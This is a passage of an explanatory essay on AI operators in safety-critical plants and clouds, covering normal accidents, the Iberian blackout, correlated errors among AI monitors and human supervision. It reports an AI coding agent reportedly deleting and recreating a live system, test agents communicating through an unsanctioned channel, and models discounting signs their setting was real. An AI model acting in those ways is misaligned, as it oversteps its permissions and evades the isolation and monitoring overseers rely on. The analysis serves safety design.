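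AWS's account doesn't mention AI. After the outage, AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much equipment a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, could remove when health checks failed. Limiting the automation's response in this way would restore some slack.

### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the collapse took under 90 seconds and affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the European network of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate and published their findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

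The voltage had become too high. Some of the power in a grid, called reactive power, moves back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and push the voltage up, while generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing it. When the voltage gets too high, protective equipment disconnects a generator to prevent damage. That generator then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further.

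| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **12:32:57** | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| **12:33:16** | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| **12:33:17** | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
| **12:33:19** | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| **12:33:21** | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

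The first three losses of generation came to about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds. Automatic systems then disconnected customers, which can stabilize a grid that has lost generation. This could not stop the collapse because the original problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further by leaving the lines more lightly loaded.

Much of the slack had already gone. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnected. Portugal's limit was 420. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose. Earlier that day, operators had damped swings in the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage.

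Spain also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

A lack of slack caused much of the damage, and poor coordination made it worse. ENTSO-E found that many protective settings broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the whole grid. Disconnections took effect almost immediately, while people had to switch on the equipment that could have lowered the voltage. Automatic switching might have connected more reactors in the 19 seconds between the first two losses, or earlier, since the voltage had begun to vary noticeably at 10:30. An ordinary voltage controller could have done this without AI. The panel's presentation does not mention AI as a cause.

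Perrow's chart places power grids among systems with mostly linear interactions, but this blackout does not fit that description well. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes it to "a combination of many interacting factors" and calls it the first of its kind. Grids may have become more complex since Perrow drew the chart, as thousands of small generators with their own automatic controls have joined them.

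### Air traffic control and reactor protection

Technology can also make a system simpler and more loosely coupled. Perrow notes that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine. His main example is air traffic control, which he thought had been complex and tightly coupled until better organisation and new technology made it less so. Narrow routes and rules about the distance between aircraft loosened the coupling once the technology for them existed.

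Dulac and colleagues describe other features that keep disturbances apart. Controllers handle cruising, arrival, and take-off and landing separately, and follow strict procedures when handing an aircraft to the next sector. Different types of aircraft use different parts of the sky. One controller at a time is normally responsible for an aircraft, which also prevents the problem of the two controllers and the tank.

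The distance between aircraft gives controllers slack. If one aircraft is 5 nautical miles behind another and flying 60 knots faster, the controller has five minutes before it catches up. Better tracking could give the controller more reliable warning, or airports could use it to fit in more flights by reducing the gap to 3 miles, which would leave three minutes.

People also provide slack. According to *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that controllers' skilled work was critical to the system's safety. Controllers build this skill through training and experience, and much of it is spread across the people in a control centre. Automating their routine work might therefore reduce slack that system diagrams don't show.

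Automatic reactor protection is the best example of a fast response that helps. It stopped the nuclear chain reaction at both Three Mile Island and Fukushima without anyone having to order a shutdown.

But automatic actions also did harm. For example, a spurious signal cut off feedwater at Davis-Besse, and cooling valves closed automatically at Fukushima. These cases do not give a failure rate, because accident reports leave out the thousands of uneventful shutdowns.

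Dropping the control rods works well because it needs no diagnosis and the reaction stays stopped unless someone withdraws the rods. It is safer for the reactor than for the grid, which would lose 10,000 megawatts if a disturbance shut down ten 1,000-megawatt reactors at once. The disconnections in Spain similarly protected individual generators but brought down the network.

### When does speed help?

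Speed is most useful when a quick action makes the whole system safe, not just the part that acts. Designers therefore have to decide how much disturbance one machine may pass to its neighbours to protect itself. For example, a generator that could tolerate high voltage for a few more seconds might give other equipment time to lower the voltage.

The readings have to keep up with the actions, and something has to limit the combined effect of all the controllers. Air traffic control does this by assigning each aircraft to one controller at a time. Many machines that have to act at the same time need either a shared plan or a cap on their total response. A single AI operator could coordinate the equipment it controls, but it could coordinate other companies' equipment only if they agreed to share information and control.

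Owners also have to leave some of the gained time unused, so that people or a simpler controller can take over. And a pause helps only if waiting is harmless. Traders could stop for five seconds because leaving contracts unsold for that long does no physical damage. But a reactor that is losing water needs its pumps running during any pause, so an AI operator would need to start them first and then use the time they provide to check its diagnosis.

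## Does an AI operator add hidden interactions of its own?

An AI operator that starts emergency pumps within a second is an extra safety device, and safety devices sometimes cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown, according to the publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that precautions add parts and connections to a system, and so may create new kinds of accident.

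### How backups can backfire

Backups look very effective if engineers treat the parts as independent and multiply their chances of failing. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that aviation depends on this multiplication. US regulators require safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, a rate that no laboratory test could demonstrate directly.

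The result is far too optimistic if one cause can disable every part, as the fire at Browns Ferry disabled several cooling systems. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, though it could have flown on one. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up after its guidance computer and an identical backup both produced a number too large to handle and shut down within milliseconds of each other.

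Backups also need something to decide when to use them. When an airliner's engine fails, electronics detect the failure, cut the fuel and adjust the rudder, so a fault in those electronics could cause an accident even when the engines work. Engineers can't simply add a backup for the electronics, because something would then have to choose between the two sets. An AI operator that switches equipment in and out would be making this kind of decision.

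Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) applies similar reasoning to nuclear security, and warns that more guards could make a plant less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons: the guards may share a weakness, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. The second problem can outweigh the benefit of a backup. If one inspector misses 10 percent of defects, adding an equally careful inspector who works independently reduces that to 1 percent. But if each inspector relies on the other and misses 40 percent, together they miss 16 percent.

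*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Having a colleague would not make an AI monitor less vigilant, though the people working with it might become so.

### When an extra safeguard still lowers the risk

These examples show that safeguards can cause accidents, but not that they cause more than they prevent. Suppose a plant would have R accidents in a given period without a safeguard. If the safeguard prevents a share s of them and causes N new ones, it lowers the total when:

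N < s × R

A safeguard that prevents six of ten accidents but causes two new ones reduces the total from ten to six. Perrow's argument establishes that safeguards cause some new accidents. Whether they cause more than they prevent depends on the safeguard, and some of the best evidence comes from aviation.

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend if another comes too close. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested one version on 500,000 simulated encounters. When both crews followed the instructions, the risk of a near collision was 1.59 percent of what it would have been without TCAS, including any near collisions that TCAS itself caused.

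TCAS has also caused trouble in ways that such a simulation leaves out. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a controller told one crew to descend while TCAS told them to climb. They obeyed the controller, the other crew descended as TCAS instructed, and the collision killed 71 people. This was close to a normal accident, because two safeguards gave opposite instructions and the crews had almost no time to work out why. *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, finds that pilots often do not respond in exactly the way TCAS is designed for. It concludes that this reduces the system's benefit and makes it less compatible with air traffic control.

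Even so, flying has become much safer. Jets flew about eight times as many hours in 2025 as in 1970, but their risk of a mid-air collision per hour was nearly a hundred times lower, which implies roughly a twelfth as many collisions a year. TCAS was not the only cause, since air traffic control and training also improved, but the new accidents it made possible did not cancel out the gains.

An AI operator has no comparable record. TCAS has a narrow job and can give only a few instructions, so engineers can simulate it half a million times and correct the problems they find. Dulac and colleagues make a similar point about lifeboats, which are useful whatever sinks the ship. An AI operator with access to a whole plant has far more ways to affect it than TCAS has to affect a flight.

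### Where the new connections come from

Suppose a plant has 20 subsystems that engineers have kept apart. If one AI operator can read and control all of them, a false reading in any subsystem could lead it to take a harmful action in any of the other 19. That makes 20 × 19 = 380 possible routes for a disturbance, and none of them appears on a drawing of the pipes and cables. The same access allows the AI to notice a fault that spreads between subsystems, so removing that access would remove much of the AI's value. A compromise is to let the AI read everything but control only one subsystem, which leaves 19 routes.

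Documents can also become part of the control system. An outdated drawing that does little harm in a filing cabinet can change what happens in the plant if an AI operator consults it during a fault. The operator's permissions also matter because they determine how far a mistake can spread. Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three, which is that the most dedicated workers bypass safety rules that get in the way of their work. An engineer who is tired of approving an agent's requests might give it broad permissions so that it no longer needs approval.

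An AI operator's behaviour may change when its developer updates the model, even if nobody changes the plant. This is also true of ordinary software, but the effects of changing a language model are harder to predict from the change itself. Ten AI components that can each be in an old or a new version have 1,024 possible combinations, and engineers will probably have tested only a few. Owners could keep a fixed version and test any new one on replays of recorded faults before accepting it. They could also update the operator and its monitor on different days, so that one bad update would not affect both.

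Agents that communicate with each other create further connections. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents may misinterpret a message or hand over a task badly, and how a wrong belief may spread from one agent to the next. For instance, one agent might suspect a burst tube and write "burst tube" in a shared log. A second agent could then treat the guess as a fact and close valves. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that such errors may spread faster when the agents are very similar.

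### Two monitors that miss the same faults

The most natural check on an AI operator is another AI system. Suppose the operator and the monitor each miss 1 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 1 fault in 10,000. But if a tenth of each system's misses have a shared cause, that cause alone makes both systems miss 0.1 percent of faults. The remaining 0.9 percent of misses can still coincide by chance:

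0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.108%

So about 11 faults in 10,000 get past both systems, eleven times as many as if the systems failed independently. This is a common-cause failure, and the shared tenth is called the beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default way to represent such failures in safety standards such as IEC 61508.

Researchers who study language models usually measure correlation instead, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to convert it into joint errors. If both systems have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

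p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models to judge whether claims were true and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models from nine developers, including several of the strongest available that June. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The table applies these figures to two monitors that each miss 1 percent of faults.

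| Correlation between misses | Faults both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 (Gorbett and colleagues) | 26 |
| 0.38 (Chen, harder test) | 39 |
| 0.46 (Chen, mixed tests) | 47 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 100 |

A second monitor is still worth having at a correlation of 0.46 because it halves the number of missed faults, though that is far less than the hundredfold improvement an owner might have expected. The figures are only a guide to what would happen in a plant. They come from test questions that the models got wrong far more than 1 percent of the time, and the correlation could be higher or lower for rare misses.

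Adding more models doesn't help as much as one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. But Chen found a similar pattern using mathematics problems with definite answers. All 67 models in a larger comparison failed on 17 of 330 problems, more than twice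 as many shared failures as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

Buying the models from different companies helps only a little. In Chen's mixed tests, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of tests, compared with 33 percent for random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, so better monitors may miss fewer faults but be less independent.

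People's errors may be less alike than AI models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors, while those between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. That suggests some of the monitors should be people. But people with the same training can also share a mistake, as the five licensed operators at Davis-Besse did when they stopped the emergency pumps.

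If the same model serves as both operator and monitor, the correlation between their errors could approach 1. A model that misreads a dark lamp as a sign of a closed valve would make that mistake in both roles. A second copy might still catch some errors if it received the readings without the first copy's explanation, much as a newcomer to a control room can. Designers would have to test how often this happens. They have reason for caution, because Kim and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers tended to overrate the less accurate ones, especially those from the grader's own company.

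### Shared evidence and the final vote

Completely different models can also fail together if they rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) calculates the smallest number of faults that could mislead enough reviewers to get a bad action approved. If three of five reviewers have to approve, and three of the five use the same outdated data feed, that number is one. Adding a sixth reviewer would not raise it unless the rule also required more approvals. The paper makes a mathematical argument and checks it with a programmed simulation rather than with working agents.

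At Three Mile Island, five AI monitors that all relied on the relief valve's indicator lamp would have been no better than one. Two copies of the same model might have done better if one had read the lamp and the other the drain-tank pressure, but they would still have shared any errors in the model's representation of how the plant works.

A system with several monitors also needs a way to combine their answers. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models extract official hazard warnings for nine chemicals from saved web pages, and combined their answers by majority vote.

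| System | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 |

The vote protected against the weakest model but did no better than the best one, though nine chemicals are too few to separate the vote from the best model reliably. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated that if the voting software itself failed on 5 percent of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. This is Downer's problem again, because adding models can't compensate for a fault in the part that chooses between them.

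Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that works even when nobody knows the right answer. Engineers could ask each monitor separately whether the relief valve is open and whether it is closed. If both monitors answer yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. But if the valve is open and both consistently answer that it is closed, the check misses the mistake. A monitor based on physics, such as one that compares the water entering and leaving, is more likely to catch it because it does not depend on a language model's answers.

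### The Kiro outage, December 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, but Amazon disputes this.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report, which was based on interviews with four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, the AWS tool, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, and the change didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required. The newspaper also reported another outage involving a different Amazon AI tool. A senior employee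 said both outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as extremely limited and says it received no customer enquiries about it. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

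The two accounts mostly differ over which cause to blame. Tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion, so Amazon is right that they mattered. But permissions only allow an action, and if the newspaper's account is correct, Kiro selected the deletion. An engineer with the same access might have selected a less drastic repair. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would let others check.

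On either account, this was an ordinary error that poor safeguards failed to prevent, rather than a normal accident. Deleting a live system has an obvious effect, and requiring a second person's approval is a familiar safeguard against it.

### The Amazon retail outages, March 2026

Three months later, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing their accounts and product prices for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. CNBC reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He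 planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon responds that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems let the mistake have a broader effect than it should have. It has updated its guidance, and denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Amazon does not say which incident this was, so there is no good reason to link the wiki to the six-hour outage.

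This incident is closer to Perrow's pattern than the Kiro outage was. An old page, an AI tool's inference, an engineer's trust in the advice and a weak limit on the damage all had to combine, and few people would have thought of the wiki as part of the shopping website. The AI tool connected the two, and it may also have hidden clues, such as the page's age, that would have warned someone reading the page directly.

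Even so, the public evidence does not show a normal accident. Bad advice from an old document is a familiar problem, and Amazon does not say that the failures interacted in a way its engineers struggled to understand. A detailed timeline could change that judgement, for example if it showed staff spending hours on the wrong explanation.

### Agents in tests, and an older outage

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicating through an unsanctioned channel during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the company's models, also in cybersecurity tests, had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

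The contact between agents was a hidden interaction in Perrow's sense, because separating the agents was supposed to prevent it. Anthropic's finding resembles the Three Mile Island crew's dismissal of a real explosion as an instrument fault. But neither AI case was mainly a normal accident, because the agents' own choices caused much of the damage and the barriers around them were too weak. Perrow's theory is about failures that combine unintentionally, so it does not fully describe a system whose parts can look for ways around a barrier.

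The clearest example of a safeguard causing a normal accident in cloud computing is the Amazon outage of 7 December 2021, which did not involve an AI agent. An automated program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable made many of its systems behave unexpectedly. According to Fortune (2021), this caused a surge of traffic that also knocked out the internal monitoring engineers needed to understand the problem. The October 2025 AWS outage, in which two automated processes interfered with each other, also fits the pattern.

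These two outages show that automation without AI can add the kind of interaction Perrow described. None of the public incidents with AI agents is as clear a case, but that is weak evidence that AI operators are safer, because there are only a few such incidents, the companies have published little detail about them, and agents have not controlled large systems for long.

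## Can people supervise an operator that is faster than they are?

People are a natural check on an AI operator because their mistakes may differ from a machine's. But a supervisor has to spot a bad action in time and know the plant well enough to choose a better one. Both become harder when the AI is fast and nearly always right.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of the problem long before modern AI, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that engineers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, but leave those operators whatever tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. People end up watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

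Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. If the owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, even an alert supervisor cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

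Taking over requires skills and knowledge of the process, and both fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice may overshoot and have to correct. It is then hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the operator's clumsy control. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

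A supervisor may also not know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Suppose a failure will do serious harm in 20 minutes, and the AI operator spends four minutes on it before asking for help. These times and the ones below are invented, except for the 15 minutes, which is the low end of Bainbridge's range.

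| | Crew running the plant by hand | Crew supervising an AI operator |
|---|---|---|
| **AI tries to diagnose the failure** | None | 4 minutes |
| **Crew learn the plant's current state** | They already know it | 15 minutes |
| **Crew diagnose the failure** | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| **Total** | 10 minutes | 29 minutes |

The crew could have handled this failure without the AI operator, but with it they understand the failure nine minutes too late. The plant may still be safer overall, because the AI may deal with many other failures that the crew would have missed. But the gap in understanding is now widest in the cases the AI cannot diagnose, which probably include many normal accidents.

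The crew also have to find out what the AI has already done. Suppose a tank has a slowly growing leak, and the AI keeps the level steady by opening a supply valve a little further every few minutes. The gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then the level falls. To the crew this looks like a sudden failure, although the leak began hours earlier. Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems should monitor the readings for unusual movements and should fail obviously.

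She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. No simulator can represent an unknown fault, so training for unknown faults has to teach general problem-solving strategies. A plant whose automation rarely needs help may therefore have to spend the most on training its operators.

### Thirty seconds to decide

Even a well-trained supervisor who knows the plant's current state may not have time to check an action. Suppose a chemical reactor will reach its temperature limit in 30 seconds. The AI operator proposes an action after 2 seconds, the action takes 5 seconds to work, and a person needs 60 seconds to check it.

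The action has to start by the 25th second, so the person has 23 seconds, enough for about 38 percent of the check. Approval is then largely a formality. The person can refuse, but the reactor will reach its limit unless someone has a better action ready. The owner has several ways to arrange the decision:

| Arrangement | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Full check before acting** | The action works at 67 seconds, 37 seconds too late |
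| **Approval at the last moment** | The action works at 30 seconds, with most of the check undone |
| **Prior authorisation** | The AI acts at once, the action works at 7 seconds, and the person checks it afterwards |
| **Holding action** | The AI slows the temperature rise to a quarter of its speed from the 7th second, so the limit is 99 seconds away and a full check fits |
| **More slack** | The owner runs the reactor cooler, so that the limit is at least 67 seconds away |

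With prior authorisation, people can spend months simulating an action and deciding when the AI may use it, but only for conditions they foresee. A holding action needs less foresight if it is safe in nearly any state of the plant. Bainbridge proposed that human operators could themselves "buy time" with responses they had practised until they were automatic, although 30 seconds is little time for that.

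More slack gives people time in every kind of failure, but it makes the reactor's maximum operating temperature much lower. If the temperature rises by 2 degrees a second, the extra 37 seconds mean running the reactor 74 degrees cooler.

When an AI operator makes too many decisions for people to approve each one, they can still supervise its general behaviour by checking a random sample. An operator that makes a decision every 2 seconds makes 1,800 an hour. A person who needs a minute to check each one can review 60 an hour, or one in 30. If 2 percent of the decisions were wrong, the sample would include about one of the 36 mistakes made each hour. These checks would not stop most of the bad actions, but they could reveal a recurring mistake within a shift.

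### Following advice and steering it

More time doesn't help if people spend it just following the machine's prompts. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods criticised a common design for expert systems, in which the program requests data, the person supplies them, and the person then accepts or rejects the program's solution. The person is responsible for the outcome but has had little part in the reasoning.

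Woods quoted a similar complaint about software for laying out circuits. The program does nearly all the work but leaves an engineer to connect the last five wires. The engineer doesn't know why the program put the parts where it did, so they have to rethink the whole layout.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, studied technicians who used such an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. Some situations were outside the program's competence, its instructions were sometimes ambiguous, and the technicians had to recover from errors. In these cases, the technicians needed to know a lot about the equipment and steer the investigation themselves, rather than just supply the data the program requested. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, concluded that having the technician just supply data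 to the program was a very brittle way to share the work when complications arose.

They describe the technician's position as a double bind. A technician is at fault for rejecting correct advice or following bad advice. Even one who rightly distrusts the advice may be blamed for failing to find the answer alone. Written procedures can create the same bind. After Three Mile Island, the managers of one nuclear plant required staff to follow every procedure word for word, although some procedures were incomplete or contradictory. The staff remained responsible for the results, so they developed a covert way of working, which one called "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

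Operators can pick up passive habits in training. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) linked passive monitoring to training that teaches operators to match each signal with a set response. They argued that passive operators are less able to detect, diagnose and correct failures. Nuclear operators trained only to approve an AI's proposals might have the same difficulty.

People can also trust a machine too much. Grabowski and Sanborn (2003), in *Human performance and embedded intelligent technology in safety-critical systems*, describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground because its crew relied on satellite navigation and did not check their position by independent means. They add that operators may refuse to use an accurate machine if they distrust it, and that their trust changes with experience. The diagnosis program DISKET improved diagnosis overall, as did the program that Sassen and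 colleagues tested, but Halden's staff saw some operators rely on DISKET blindly.

### When a supervisor makes the result worse

Woods treated the supervisor as a filter that should let good solutions through and stop bad ones, and warned that the person and machine together might do worse than the machine alone. Let a be the share of the AI's proposals that are right, c the share of wrong proposals that the supervisor catches, and f the share of right proposals that the supervisor rejects by mistake. Suppose, generously, that the supervisor always finds the right action after catching a wrong one, and that rejecting a right proposal always leads to a wrong action. The share of right actions is then:

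a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

The table shows the result for a supervisor who catches 70 percent of wrong proposals and rejects 5 percent of right ones.

| AI's proposals that are right | Right actions with the supervisor |
|---|---|
| 80% | 90% |
| 95% | About 94% |
| 99% | About 95% |

This supervisor greatly improves a mediocre AI operator but makes a very good one worse. The supervisor stops helping once the AI is right about 93 percent of the time. A real supervisor of a very good AI would probably also catch a smaller share of its mistakes, because they would have had less practice at finding them.

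But the formula counts all mistakes equally. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, then out of every 10,000 proposals, the supervisor would catch 70 wrong ones and reject 495 right ones. If a needless rejection only stops production for a while, and a wrong action can melt the core, those 70 catches could easily outweigh the 495 needless rejections. The supervisor is worth having if the average wrong action does more than about seven times as much harm as the average needless rejection.

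### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument implies that more automation will improve routine work but leave people less able to cope when it fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found this trade-off, and also found that people were less aware of the situation when more was automated. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. An AI operator that recommends closing a valve would therefore carry more of this risk than one that only points out a hot drain pipe.

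In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in a nuclear plant simulator and did not find the expected pattern. Nuclear operators work in crews, with long training and detailed procedures, so they may be better protected against the automation's failures than people doing simpler laboratory tasks. The trade-off could also have been present but hard to detect, because many other things affect performance in a realistic simulator. Either way, the laboratory results are not a reliable guide to how much worse a trained crew would do when the automation fails.

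Bainbridge reviewed older experiments that also gave mixed results. Manual control worked better than automatic control when people had a single variable to manage, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, perhaps because the autopilot was handling those conditions. They planned more in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. The emergency finding fits Derivan's account of Davis-Besse, where he stayed back from the panels and had time to think. An AI operator that took over the small tasks could also give a supervisor time to think, if the supervisor still followed what was happening.

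Computer help can also take more time than it saves. In one experiment Bainbridge mentions, performance was worse with the computer because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's too.

### Can an explanation be quick enough?

An explanation could shorten the 60-second check by directing the supervisor to the relevant evidence. Woods and colleagues cite an experiment in which people assembling an electrical circuit made more errors with a bare list of steps than with instructions that also explained how the steps related to the device. The explanation helped them understand what they were doing, and a supervisor would need that kind of understanding to notice when a recommendation did not fit the situation.

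But reading an explanation takes time that supervisors need for checking it. At four words a second, a person with 23 seconds would spend all of it reading 92 words. A shorter explanation that names an instrument to check would be more useful. At Three Mile Island, for example, an AI operator could have reported, "The relief valve is probably open. Drain-tank pressure is too high for a closed valve." Someone could have checked the gauge, but they would have had to leave the main working area to see it.

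An explanation can be clear and still wrong. An AI operator with the crew's mistaken idea of the pressurizer could have clearly explained that the level was rising because there was too much water. The level was rising, so a quick look at the gauge would have seemed to confirm the explanation. A better explanation would also include the reading that would prove it wrong. Woods recommended treating a machine's output as evidence for the person to weigh. He also asked whether a program that offers its own solution would broaden or narrow people's search for other explanations.

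Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, consider what happens when people don't have time to understand an AI system's advice. In their invented example, the system advises air traffic controllers on where to fit in an aircraft that needs to land unexpectedly. They based it on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. If controllers often can't understand the recommendations in time, they may start to ignore them all, or they may follow them without understanding them. A recommendation that keeps changing is even harder to understand in time, because each change can force the controller to start again.

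This is an analysis of what could go wrong, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often controllers would do either. Larwood and colleagues also suggest checking for unusual patterns in the advice that operators accept. If a supervisor regularly approves proposals within three seconds when a proper check takes 60, the approvals are not an effective safeguard.

Faster explanations may not be enough for people to supervise an AI operator if its reasoning becomes less visible. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

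### Which decisions should people give up?

There is a strong case for removing people from the fastest decisions when they cannot do anything useful in the time available. Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost, for failures that develop within a few seconds, as can happen in a pressurized water reactor. Waiting for a person's approval would only delay that response. Requiring approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. Woods and colleagues quote the principle that people who remain responsible for safe operation must keep "effective authority", and a supervisor who has 23 seconds for a check that takes 60 does not really have it. In such cases, responsibility for an automatic action should lie with the people who authorised it in advance.

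One objection is that people can't authorise in advance the right response to a failure that nobody has imagined. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, calls human variability "an indispensable asset". At Browns Ferry, the operators kept the core covered by using pumps meant for other purposes. People who never make quick decisions may also lose the skill and knowledge they need for slower ones. People also sometimes prevent a disaster by refusing to act, as officers did when a faulty chip produced false warnings of a missile attack.

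People should be most willing to hand over decisions where acting unnecessarily does little harm but acting late does a lot. Dropping a reactor's control rods is one example, since an unnecessary shutdown costs money. A simple backup controller may be enough for many of these decisions. Where a wrong action could be worse than waiting, as with a missile launch that could start a war, the AI operator should take a holding action and leave the larger decision to people who have had time to check it.

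Some processes may fail too fast for people to respond, and have neither a safe holding action nor an automatic response reliable enough to act alone. Bainbridge argued that nobody should build such a process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.
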